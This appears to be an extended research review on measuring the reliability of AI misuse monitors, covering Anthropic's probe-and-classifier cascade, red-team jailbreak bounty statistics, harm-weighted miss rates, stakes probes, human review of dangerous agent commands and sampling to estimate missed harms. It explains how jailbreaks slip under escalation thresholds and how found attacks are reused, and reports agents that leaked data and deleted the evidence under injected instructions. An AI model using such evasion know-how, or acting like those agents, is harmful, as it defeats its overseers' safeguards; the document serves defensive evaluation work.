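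Smaller student models seem easier to fool. In *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026), cutting a student from 11 million parameters to 1 million lowered its accuracy by 4.8 points on unaltered images and by 5.8 to 7.5 points under attack. In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) looked for training images that networks never learned to classify correctly, even after training designed to resist attacks. All 60 versions of a small network failed on the same 8,979 images, compared with 1,559 for the largest network.

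Choosing a more robust teacher doesn't reliably solve this. Lee and Chung argue that a strong teacher is confident about images that the student can't learn properly, so the student memorises irrelevant noise to match it. A teacher that is uncertain about those images does less damage. The difference in size probably doesn't fully explain the problem, since *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) found no consistent trend when it sorted its results by the teacher's architecture. The judge that is hardest to fool may therefore not be the best one to distil into a robust monitor.

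### Useful answers and fallible judges

Getting a prompt past the monitor is of little use to an attacker if the model then answers poorly. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the Anthropic paper that described the all-layer probe, tested how much two attacks on an earlier system reduced the model's abilities. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of graduate-level science questions without the attacks, 32.3% with the first attack, and 49.0% with the second. The questions are multiple-choice with four options, so 32.3% is only slightly better than guessing.

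This makes some of D useless to an attacker, but the loss varied a lot between the two attacks, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find others with a smaller loss. The effect on the bound is small in any case. If only 20 of the 100 missed exchanges in the running example gave useful answers, the bound would become empty at a k of 50,000 rather than 10,000.

Adversarial inputs may also fool the judge. In *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?* (2022), images altered to fool a teacher fooled its distilled students about half the time, more often than they fooled a student trained without the teacher. Images altered to fool an unrelated network fooled both kinds of student about equally, so the distilled students had apparently picked up their teacher's weaknesses. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (2021) reports that a teacher is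 sometimes wrong on the altered images used to train its student. Among language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro missed about a third of the automated red-teaming prompts in the Google DeepMind study.

Inputs that fool both the judge and the monitor still do harm, but they are outside D because the two agree on them. If the judge and monitor in the running example both overlook another 250 harmful exchanges, 350 in a million get through, and the bound becomes vacuous once k reaches about 2,900. A fallible judge therefore makes the attacker's task easier, and sending more traffic to the judge would fix only part of the problem.

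### Combining a probe with a classifier

A developer can shrink the set of inputs that get through by combining monitors that make different errors. Suppose a second monitor also misses 10% of the harmful exchanges in the running example, and the system blocks anything that either monitor flags. If their misses are independent, only 10 harmful exchanges get through, and the bound becomes uninformative at k = 100,000. If they miss the same exchanges, the second monitor adds only false alarms.

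*Constitutional Classifiers++*, released in January 2026, is the most thoroughly tested system of this kind. Anthropic trains these classifiers to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. The training uses synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a list of rules about what the model may and may not help with. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to compute costs.

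In the new system, a linear probe reads the activations from every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model writes its reply. The team developed the probe on Claude Sonnet 4. They also fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 into a larger classifier and trained the probe to reproduce its scores (soft labels). During training, they averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time. Using more than a quarter of the available examples did not help.

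When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, including both the prompt and the reply. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

For a month, the team ran the system on real traffic without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the system would have refused 0.05%, or fewer than one in 100 escalated exchanges. Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the compute for Claude Opus 4 traffic.

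To see whether the probe and the Haiku classifier make different errors, Cunningham and colleagues ran several monitors on about 7,000 exchanges from people who had tried to break earlier systems and whose exchanges had not been used in training. They then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of monitors, which is high when both rank the exchanges in nearly the same order of suspicion. The Haiku classifier's correlation with the probe was lower than its correlation with a smaller language model, even though all three had learned from the same kind of data. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than combining the two language models.

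This is good evidence that the probe adds something, but rank correlation is an indirect measure, because two monitors can order most exchanges differently and still both give the same few attacks a low score. The team chose each pair's weights on the test exchanges, though equal weights did almost as well when combining the probe with the Haiku classifier. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often.

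As in any cascade, an attack that keeps the probe's score below the escalation threshold never reaches the Haiku classifier. The main protection against this is the low threshold, which leads the probe to escalate about 110 times as much traffic as the system refuses.

### What the red-team counts can support

Testing a system on a fixed set of old attacks can't show how well it withstands people who adapt to it. Anthropic therefore paid outsiders to attack four systems in turn, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The team counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it elicited answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

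The previous generation used one classifier for prompts and another for replies. The exchange classifier replaced both and reads the reply together with the prompt. The two-stage cascade put a small language model in front of a larger one, and the final system used the probe instead. The table adds 95% confidence intervals, calculated assuming that successes occur independently at a constant rate.

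| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | 95% interval | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 | 0.050% |

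The final system has the lowest rate of the four, and Cunningham and colleagues describe it as the most robust. However, all four intervals overlap heavily, and the final system's interval covers the estimated rates of the other three. If the final system were no better than the previous generation, a split at least this favourable to it would occur about 15% of the time. The counts give no basis for ranking the three newer systems.

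Pooling those three gives a somewhat clearer result, with 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. A difference that large in their favour would arise by chance about 4.5% of the time. All three read the prompt and reply together, so the counts are moderate evidence that reading them together helps, but very little evidence that the probe does.

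Even these calculations are generous, because the attempts weren't independent. One participant might send thousands of variations on a single idea. The campaigns also differed. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, handed out practice questions and paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions. Practice should have improved the attacks, and the new rewards could have discouraged people from reporting partial successes. The protected model also changed, though the team thinks this mattered little.

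The discovery times are also hard to compare. Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and its one vulnerability took 30 hours to find, which the paper notes is the longest minimum discovery time of the four systems. But the fastest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if both systems are equally hard to break.

No participant found an attack that made either of the last two systems answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Participants had found four such attacks on the previous generation and one on the exchange classifier. Experts working outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of questions, for the two-stage cascade, but they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Finding no such attack in more than half a million attempts therefore did not mean that none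 existed.

The final system's refusal rate is much better established than its robustness because it was measured on a month of real traffic. That rate is usually compared with the 0.38% published for the first generation, an 87% reduction. Compared with the team's own version of the previous generation, the reduction is only about a third, and the exchange classifier and the cascade both refused less than the final system.

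### Effort and repeated attempts

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for biological misuse, the expert time needed to find one rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reports that its testers have also got past Constitutional Classifiers.

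Once attackers find an attack, they can reuse it. If an attack that took 30 hours to find works for 1,000 requests, the search took less than two minutes per request. The protection from a long search therefore depends on how quickly the developer discovers and blocks the attack.

A case from June 2026 shows both the speed and the limits of such a repair. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Amazon researchers bypassed Claude Fable 5's safeguards against use in cyberattacks. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model worldwide. The government lifted the controls 19 days later, and Anthropic restored the model with a new classifier that it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding.

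The 99% applies only to a method that Anthropic already knew about. An estimate for other methods would require testing on attacks held out from training. Tian and colleagues tried a similar repair on image classifiers, training a small correction model on the disagreements they had found. It corrected at most 48% of the disagreements.

The search can also reveal the attacker. An ordinary user of the final Anthropic system would have about one in 2,000 queries refused, while someone probing its limits would have far more refused. Cunningham and colleagues used this difference to exclude people who had joined the reward programme for other reasons. They counted only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, 100 times the rate on real traffic. A working biologist might also get many refusals, so a high rate is a reason to investigate an account but doesn't prove an attack.

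AISI recommends monitoring that looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions instead of assessing each one alone. Its testers used accounts exempt from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably have gotten a standard account banned. Real attackers also make repeated attempts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes sophisticated groups that continuously test the company's safeguards.

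Detecting misuse spread over many requests requires a record of those requests, but some business customers don't allow Anthropic to retain their conversations. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a system for these customers that entered public testing in November 2026. It looks for this kind of misuse while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Such a system can count only the attempts that reach the service and that it can link together, so an attacker who spreads requests over unconnected accounts is harder to notice.

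Counting refusals also stops working once an attacker has found a reliable method, because the attacker then triggers few of them. Finding that attacker requires a monitor that makes different errors. It can run after the reply and doesn't have to block anything. Zhang and colleagues report that, since June 2026, Claude's assessments of its own conversations have uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified, and that Anthropic has used the assessments to improve its other classifiers.

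## High-stakes inputs

An input is high-stakes if a wrong decision about it could do a lot of harm. It need not be rare or adversarial. Programmers ask coding agents to change live databases every day, with no bad intent, and one mistaken command can delete customers' records. Adversarial inputs can also be low-stakes, such as a persistent attacker's attempts to make a chatbot swear. A monitor could therefore handle rare and adversarial inputs well and still make its errors on high-stakes ones.

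### Expected harm

A miss rate counts every miss equally. To take stakes into account, give each harmful input x a number h(x) for the harm it does if the monitor clears it, and add these numbers up over all the misses:

H = Σ h(x)

H is the expected harm from running the monitor on similar traffic. Suppose that, of the 1,000 harmful exchanges in the running example, 990 are minor and do one unit of harm each, while 10 are severe and do 1,000 units each. The monitor misses 100 exchanges, of which 95 are minor and 5 are severe. A second monitor misses 149 minor exchanges and one severe one.

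| | Running example | Second monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate | 10% | 15% |
| Severe exchanges missed | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Total harm of misses | 5,095 | 1,149 |
| Share of harm prevented | 53.6% | 89.5% |

The second monitor misses 50% more exchanges than the first but lets through less than a quarter of the harm. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) uses the measure in the last row, which is one minus the ratio of the cost of missed failures to the cost of all failures. It also reports recall on severe failures alone (collisions and near-misses).

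Harm weights are usually rough judgements. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for medical advice, weights mild, moderate and severe harms 1:8:24. The researchers chose those multipliers because they gave stable rankings of the models, not because they had measured the harm to patients. A rough ratio is often enough to tell which of two monitors is safer. Suppose the first monitor has 95 minor misses and 5 severe ones, the second has 149 minor misses and 1 severe one, and a severe miss does w times as much harm as a minor one. The total harms are then 95 + 5w and 149 + w, so the second monitor is safer whenever w is above 13.5. It would be safer at a ratio of 24 but not at 8.

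A bigger difficulty is that H depends on very few inputs. One more severe miss would nearly double the second monitor's total.

*Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) graded the actions of AI agents that had read malicious instructions hidden in their material. The scale runs from 0, for no harmful effect, to 5, where somebody gains new access, and 6, for a chain of escalating harmful actions. One defence, which marks off untrusted text, cut the attack success rate against GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%, but the number of episodes at levels 5 and 6 rose from one to three, out of 50 in each condition.

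The counts are too small to support Owiredu-Ashley's conclusion that the attacks the defence failed to stop became more dangerous. If the defence made no difference, a split at least as uneven as one against three would occur about 60% of the time, and the fall in the success rate could also be due to chance. The example shows that a success rate and a severity measure can move in opposite directions, but not that this defence makes the worst outcomes more common.

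### Misses at each level of severity

Few studies report how often a cheap monitor and its judge disagree at each level of severity. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) comes closest. It compares judge models of five sizes using a "critical-miss rate", the share of cases rated critical or high by the largest judge that a smaller judge rated low or passed. The rate was 44% for the smallest judge and near 10% for the medium and large ones. When rerun, the largest judge disagreed with itself in this way about 4% of the time, so some of the disagreement is just inconsistency. According to the paper, a judge can downgrade severe cases and still rank the systems it assesses in the right order, so a high rank correlation with the largest judge doesn't rule the problem out.

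The self-assessment monitor that Zhang and colleagues tested missed a smaller share of high-priority conversations than of flagged conversations overall.

In *BingoGuard*, Yin, Laban and colleagues (2025) compared several safety classifiers with human-checked severity labels. Their test set has 988 responses to harmful requests, at four levels of severity. For invasions of privacy, level 1 is general discussion, level 2 general instruction, level 3 detailed instruction and level 4 instruction that a reader could act on directly. The table gives miss rates in percent. All the models except GPT-4o have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the team trained the last one listed.

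| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 2 | 91.5 | 60.3 | 26.6 | 34.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89.8 | 53.6 | 22.7 | 24.7 |
| WildGuard | 93.5 | 50.0 | 14.0 | 16.6 |
| MD-Judge | 82.8 | 37.7 | 9.7 | 9.6 |
| ShieldGemma | 85.3 | 30.1 | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| GPT-4o | 78.9 | 31.5 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| BingoGuard | 80.7 | 24.8 | 4.8 | 3.3 |

Every model missed far fewer severe responses than mild ones. Part of this gap reflects differences in policy, since many level 1 responses would count as safe under other definitions. The improvement mostly stops between levels 3 and 4, and the first three classifiers did slightly worse on the most severe responses. Only Llama Guard 2's drop of 7.8 points is close to statistically significant.

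With GPT-4o as the judge, a weak monitor's disadvantage grows with severity, at least in relative terms. Llama Guard 3's miss rate is 1.1 times GPT-4o's at severity level 1 and 3.7 times at level 4. This does not hold for all small models, since ShieldGemma and BingoGuard both missed fewer level 4 responses than GPT-4o did. The labels are also uncertain, because three people who labelled the same responses had a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.53.

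A developer can't find the severe cases by looking for the highest scores. Llama Guard 3 gave unsafe responses an average probability of being unsafe above 0.9 at every severity level. For 56 of the 279 requests with several responses, it ranked the responses in an order that contradicted their severity, and BingoGuard did so for 80. A monitor trained on yes-or-no labels learns how likely a response is to be harmful, which is different from how much harm it would do.

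Frontier judges may have trouble with severity too. Owiredu-Ashley had three of them grade 188 episodes, and they matched the level assigned by a rule-based program 86% to 97% of the time. But there were only three level 6 chains, and all three judges graded each of them level 4. The paper calls this a shared blind spot, though the judges may have been right. In these chains, the agent sent data to an outsider and then deleted the email. The paper's table puts sending at level 4 and deleting at level 3, but level 6 requires severity to rise from one step to the next.

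### Stakes and the threshold

Suppose a monitor gives an input a well-calibrated probability p of being harmful. A miss would do harm h, and a false alarm would cost c. Clearing the input then costs p · h on average, and flagging it costs (1 − p) · c, so flagging is better when

p > c / (c + h)

The right threshold falls as the stakes rise. It should be 50% if a miss is as bad as a false alarm, but about 0.1% if a miss is 1,000 times as bad. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) similarly recommends that classifiers that decide which tools an agent may use should lean towards denying high-risk tools and permitting low-risk ones.

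A monitor with a single threshold makes the same trade-off between misses and false alarms on every input. The Gemini study set that trade-off by weighting false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, misses at 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. Kramár and colleagues chose these weights because attacks are very rare and the system should almost never flag an ordinary prompt, while flagging an occasional security question is acceptable. The weight of 2 affected only the final test scores, because the validation data used to set the threshold contained no harmless security questions.

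In the running example, these weights of 50 for false alarms and 5 for misses make each miss count as much as about 100 false alarms. The weights apply to rates, and one percentage point is 9,990 harmless exchanges but only 10 harmful ones. A one-point rise in the false-alarm rate (9,990 exchanges) therefore cancels out a ten-point fall in the miss rate (100 exchanges).

The team had first tried a weight of 1 on misses, which by the same arithmetic counts a miss as equal to only 20 false alarms. They raised the weight because the miss rates were extremely high. The table shows the rolling-window probe's error rates under both weightings, in percent.

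| Error | Weight of 5 on misses | Weight of 1 on misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 6.7 | 2.0 |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6 | 16.7 |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.3 | 39.4 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4 | 7.7 |
| Red-teaming prompts missed | 42.5 | 69.6 |

In the running example, using the rates for coding prompts and short attacks, the lower weight would avoid about 4,900 false alarms and add about 81 misses, or about 60 false alarms avoided per extra miss. That is an improvement if a miss is as bad as 20 false alarms, but not if it is as bad as 100. The threshold may not explain the whole difference, because the weights also determined which of the 100 training runs the team selected.

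Neither weighting accounts for an attack's severity. Within each test set, a request that could shut down a hospital's network counts no more than a request for a trivial script.

False alarms can also do harm, so c should include more than annoyance. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) points out that users tired of false refusals may switch the safeguard off or give an agent broader permissions. Anthropic reports similar behaviour among Claude Code users. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and about half of active command-line users have written rules that approve some shell commands in advance.

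### Probes for high-stakes conversations

A developer who wants to vary the threshold with the stakes needs a way to estimate them with little compute. In 2025, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes for this purpose on the activations of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. They call an interaction high-stakes if its context indicates that the model's output or actions could have substantial real-world consequences. A request for medical or investment advice can qualify even if the question and answer are harmless.

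They trained the probes on about 8,000 synthetic examples. GPT-4o wrote pairs of situations with the same subject and similar people, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then wrote messages that someone in each situation might send. The messages varied in tone, length, style and language. GPT-4o also scored the stakes of each message from 1 to 10. They discarded messages with middling scores or low confidence, then removed examples that depended too heavily on telltale words such as "emergency" or "trivial".

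The six test sets were quite different from the training data and included medical reports, conversations between doctors and patients, social media posts about mental health, attempts to get harmful answers from chatbots, and records of models using software tools. The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters, while using roughly a millionth of the computation. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse, so the probes had learned to detect more than alarming words.

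AUROC overstates how well the probes would perform at a practical threshold. With false alarms limited to 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language-model monitor caught 55%, so neither would be adequate alone. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* suggests using a probe as a first filter with a false-alarm rate of 20% to 40%, which catches many more high-stakes cases. If most traffic is low-stakes, that would send 200,000 to 400,000 of every million exchanges to the second stage, compared with 10,000 in the running example.

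Adding 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe will run raised its average AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94. With 256 examples, it rose above 0.97, higher than for any of the prompted language models, and the synthetic data was still useful. But the team did not fine-tune the language models on the same examples, so this result doesn't show that probes would outperform language models given the same data.

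The best way of combining tokens also differed from the one in the Gemini study. Probes that used every token did best, and those that used only the highest-scoring token or window did worse. McKenzie and colleagues think this is because the stakes usually depend on the whole conversation, whereas a cyberattack request can take up just a few lines. A developer who wants probes for both high-stakes inputs and cyberattacks may need to build them differently.

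Most of the failures that the team found by hand were failures to account for context. One probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes, but not when the word "emergency" was removed. A serious message could score lower if it included humour, ethical language (as in a request about "responsible money laundering"), or a harmless setting (such as a travel plan for Barcelona followed by a request for ways to harass people). On the mental health posts, the probes did worse than almost all the language models, and the team does not know why.

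GPT-4o labelled both the training and test data, so a probe may have learned GPT-4o's pattern of labelling stakes. When the researchers labelled about 20 examples from each test set themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o 86.7% of the time and with each other 77.6% of the time. GPT-4o's labels are therefore reasonable by human standards, but the test sets left out the ambiguous cases that real traffic would contain. The probes also consistently estimated lower stakes than GPT-4o did. A developer who put those estimates straight into the threshold formula would set the threshold too high and miss more of the harm.

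A stakes probe estimates how much a problem would matter, but it can't detect whether there is one. McKenzie and colleagues suggest combining it with other probes, since a model deceiving its user is a more urgent problem in a high-stakes conversation than in a trivial one.

### Human reviewers and dangerous commands

People do not always review high-stakes decisions well. Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic compared its two-stage classifier with 1,053 paid professional testers. The testers used the coding agent in an environment set up for the study and approved or refused its actions. They knew the researchers were evaluating them, but not what the researchers were measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no real effect.

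The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic's counts are enough to calculate the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed. So human review was weakest on the commands that the classifier failed to block.

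The testers also became less cautious during a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The gap is far too large to be chance, but the testers had little reason to be careful, since they weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something. A programmer might recognise a threat to a familiar database that a stranger would overlook. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual, and real users approve 97% of permission requests. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones each side would have stopped.

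The testers were also closer to cheap monitors than to expensive judges, because they answered dozens of permission requests while trying to finish something else. The study is strong evidence against relying on that kind of approval, but it provides little evidence about how well an expert would judge a single serious case with time to investigate it.

Anthropic also compared real manually approved and auto mode sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Deleting rows from a production database scored 7 for harm, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. Harm of level 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions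 and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Auto mode had the lower rate at every level of severity.

This comparison uses real work, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both percentages are shares of flagged sessions. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions of each kind, with serious harm in 63 of each. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though auto mode prevented no harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Auto mode sessions can run longer, which gives them more opportunities for harm, so the percentages could understate the classifier's advantage.

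Another problem is that the grader is a model. If it tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier, it will miss some of the harmful actions the classifier allowed, and auto mode will look safer than it is. Having independent experts grade a sample would help show whether it does. Anthropic, which sells the product, designed and published both comparisons, although an outside company recruited the testers and recorded their decisions.

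*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) cites an external evaluation of auto mode in which 36.8% of actions fell outside the classifier's scope and the miss rate was as high as 81%, compared with Anthropic's 11%. The choice of test actions probably explains much of the difference, since a clearly dangerous command is easier to recognise than one that merely exceeds what the user authorised.

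Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. They may do this better than they answer routine requests. In Anthropic's usage data, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. People reject plans for many reasons besides danger, but the difference suggests that they pay more attention when the agent asks less often and the decision is substantial.

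## Choosing which inputs the judge should label

Developers often collect judge labels by sending the judge whatever the monitor flags. This adds little work, because somebody has to review the flags anyway, and it can produce thousands of labels. But none of those labels cover the monitor's misses, which are all among the exchanges it didn't flag.

### Verification bias

Medical statisticians call the resulting error verification bias. Doctors often have a cheap test, such as a blood test for prostate cancer, and an expensive one that settles the diagnosis, such as a biopsy. Most people with a normal result on the cheap test never have the expensive one. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer.

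| Scan result | People | Had a biopsy | Biopsy found cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the people who had biopsies, the scan caught 50 of the 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But three-quarters of the people with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so this count leaves out most of the missed cancers. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. It assumes that the people who had biopsies were typical of everyone with the same scan result, and scales each group up to its full size:

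recall = n₁p₁ / (n₁p₁ + n₀p₀)

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people with abnormal and normal scans, and p₁ and p₀ are the shares of biopsies that found cancer in each group. The corrected recall is 66.7 / (66.7 + 50), or 57%.

Precision doesn't need this correction. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that it stays unbiased as long as the cheap test's result alone decides who gets the expensive test. Labelling only the flagged exchanges in the running example therefore gives the correct precision. But it also makes recall appear to be 100%, however many harmful exchanges the monitor missed, because every labelled exchange is one the monitor flagged.

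Labelling the cleared exchanges that users complained about wouldn't solve the problem. Those exchanges are probably more harmful than the rest of the pool, so p₀ would be too high, and they would include few of the harms that nobody reports. The bias is easy to overlook. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

The correction also becomes unreliable when the judge finds very few misses. The corrected recall would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one, and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers cite a study of a cervical cancer test in 435 participants that reported a corrected recall of 100%. The study had found no missed cases, and a single one would have lowered the figure to 70%. A monitor for rare harms has the same problem, because even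 a large sample of cleared exchanges will contain few misses.

### A random sample of the unflagged pool

Suppose the developer can afford 5,000 judge labels for the 990,000 unflagged exchanges, which hide 100 misses. In simple random sampling, every exchange has the same chance of selection. If the judge finds k misses in a sample of n from a pool of N, the estimated total is

M̂ = N · k/n

Each miss in the sample therefore stands for 198 in the pool. The sample contains half a miss on average. The judge finds no misses about 60% of the time, which gives an estimated recall of 100%. It finds one about 30% of the time, which gives 82%, and two or more the remaining 9% of the time, which gives 69% or less. None of these estimates is close to the true recall of 90%.

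The standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, is

SE = N · √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share of the pool that the monitor missed. Here it is about 141 misses, which is more than the number of misses there are.

Finding nothing harmful in the sample is weak evidence that the monitor works. To see how many misses a clean sample allows, find the value of p at which a sample with no hits would have only a 5% chance:

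(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With 5,000 labels, p could be as high as 0.0006, which would mean 594 misses in the pool. Recall could then be as low as 900/1,494, or 60%. A developer could truthfully report that a frontier model had checked 5,000 cleared exchanges and found no harm, even though the monitor was missing 40% of the harmful exchanges.

Buying more random labels improves the estimate of the miss rate only slowly. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) examines how social media platforms could report the recall of their moderation filters under EU law. It calculates that if one cleared item in 1,000 is a violation, estimating that rate to within 20% takes about 96,000 random labels. Misses in the running example are ten times rarer, so the same formula gives about 951,000 labels. That would use up most of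 the pool, and correcting for this lowers the number only to about 485,000.

### Dividing the pool by score

Stratified sampling divides the pool into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. The estimate and its standard error are

M̂ = Σ Nₕ · p̂ₕ

SE = √( Σ Nₕ² · σₕ²/nₕ )

Here Nₕ is the size of stratum h, nₕ is the number of labels it gets, p̂ₕ is the share of those labels that are misses, and σₕ is the standard deviation of the verdicts in the stratum, √(pₕ(1 − pₕ)). The estimate is unbiased for any division of the pool, as long as every stratum gets some labels, but a poor division makes it less precise.

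An obvious way to form strata is to group exchanges by the monitor's score. In the earlier table of scores, the 20,000 highest-scoring unflagged exchanges held 30 of the misses. Suppose the monitor ranks exchanges better, and the top 20,000 hold 80 misses while the other 970,000 hold 20. It seems natural to label mostly where the misses are, so the developer has the judge label 4,000 exchanges from the top group and 1,000 from the rest.

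The judge now finds 16 misses on average rather than half a miss, but the standard error is still about 141. The 4,000 labels measure the top group well, contributing a standard error of only 20. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the rest, where each label stands for 970 exchanges, so one miss would add 970 to the estimate.

For a given number of labels, the standard error is smallest when each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size multiplied by its standard deviation:

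nₕ = n · Nₕσₕ / Σ Nₖσₖ

When misses are rare, Nₕσₕ is close to √(NₕMₕ), where Mₕ is the number of misses in the stratum. This is about 1,260 for the top group and 4,400 for the low-scoring exchanges, which should therefore get about 78% of the labels.

The table compares four ways of dividing the 5,000 labels. The last column shows how many misses the low-scoring group could still contain, at the 5% level, if the judge found none there.

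| Labels in the top 20,000 | Labels in the other 970,000 | Standard error | Misses still possible in the other 970,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 141 | 2,910 |
| 2,500 | 2,500 | 92 | 1,164 |
| 1,114 (optimal) | 3,886 | 80 | 749 |
| 101 (proportional to size) | 4,899 | 140 | 594 |

Even with the optimal split, the judge finds no misses in the low-scoring group 92% of the time. The usual result is an estimate of about 80 misses, all from the top group. The formula then understates the standard error, because it estimates σₕ as zero for any group with no observed misses. The problem is worse with the 4,000/1,000 split. If the low-scoring group held 1,000 misses, more than the monitor's 900 catches, a sample of 1,000 would still contain none of them about 36% of the time. The developer should report the bound for the low-scoring group as well as the overall standard error.

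The optimal split depends on how many misses each stratum holds, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Wei and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample in each stratum and using it to estimate σₕ. They add one imaginary violation and one imaginary harmless item to each pilot, so that a stratum whose pilot contains no violations still gets labels. This works when violations are fairly common. In the running example, a pilot of 50 in the top group would find no misses about 82% of the time. The two groups would then look the same, and the developer would divide the labels roughly in proportion to size, with hardly any gain over random sampling. *Near Optimal Stratified Sampling* (2019) warns that spending too many labels on learning the variances leads back to nearly uniform sampling. An equal split needs no pilot, and in this example it does almost as well as the optimum.

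Wei and colleagues tested their method on comments from six Reddit forums. They used a language model trained to recognise personal attacks to divide the comments into eight strata. The method needed 15% to 42% fewer labels than random sampling, and in a simulation on comments from news sites, the best version needed about half as many. But personal attacks made up 1.5% to 7% of the visible Reddit comments, roughly 150 to 700 times the share of misses in the running example's unflagged pool.

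The savings also depend on how well the score ranks the misses. In the earlier distribution, the top 20,000 held only 30 misses. The optimal split then assigns 91% of the labels to the rest and still has a standard error of about 127.

### Drawing inputs by score

Importance sampling gives each exchange its own chance of selection and needs no strata. If each draw selects exchange i with probability qᵢ, the estimate from n draws is

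M̂ = (1/n) · Σ yᵢ/qᵢ

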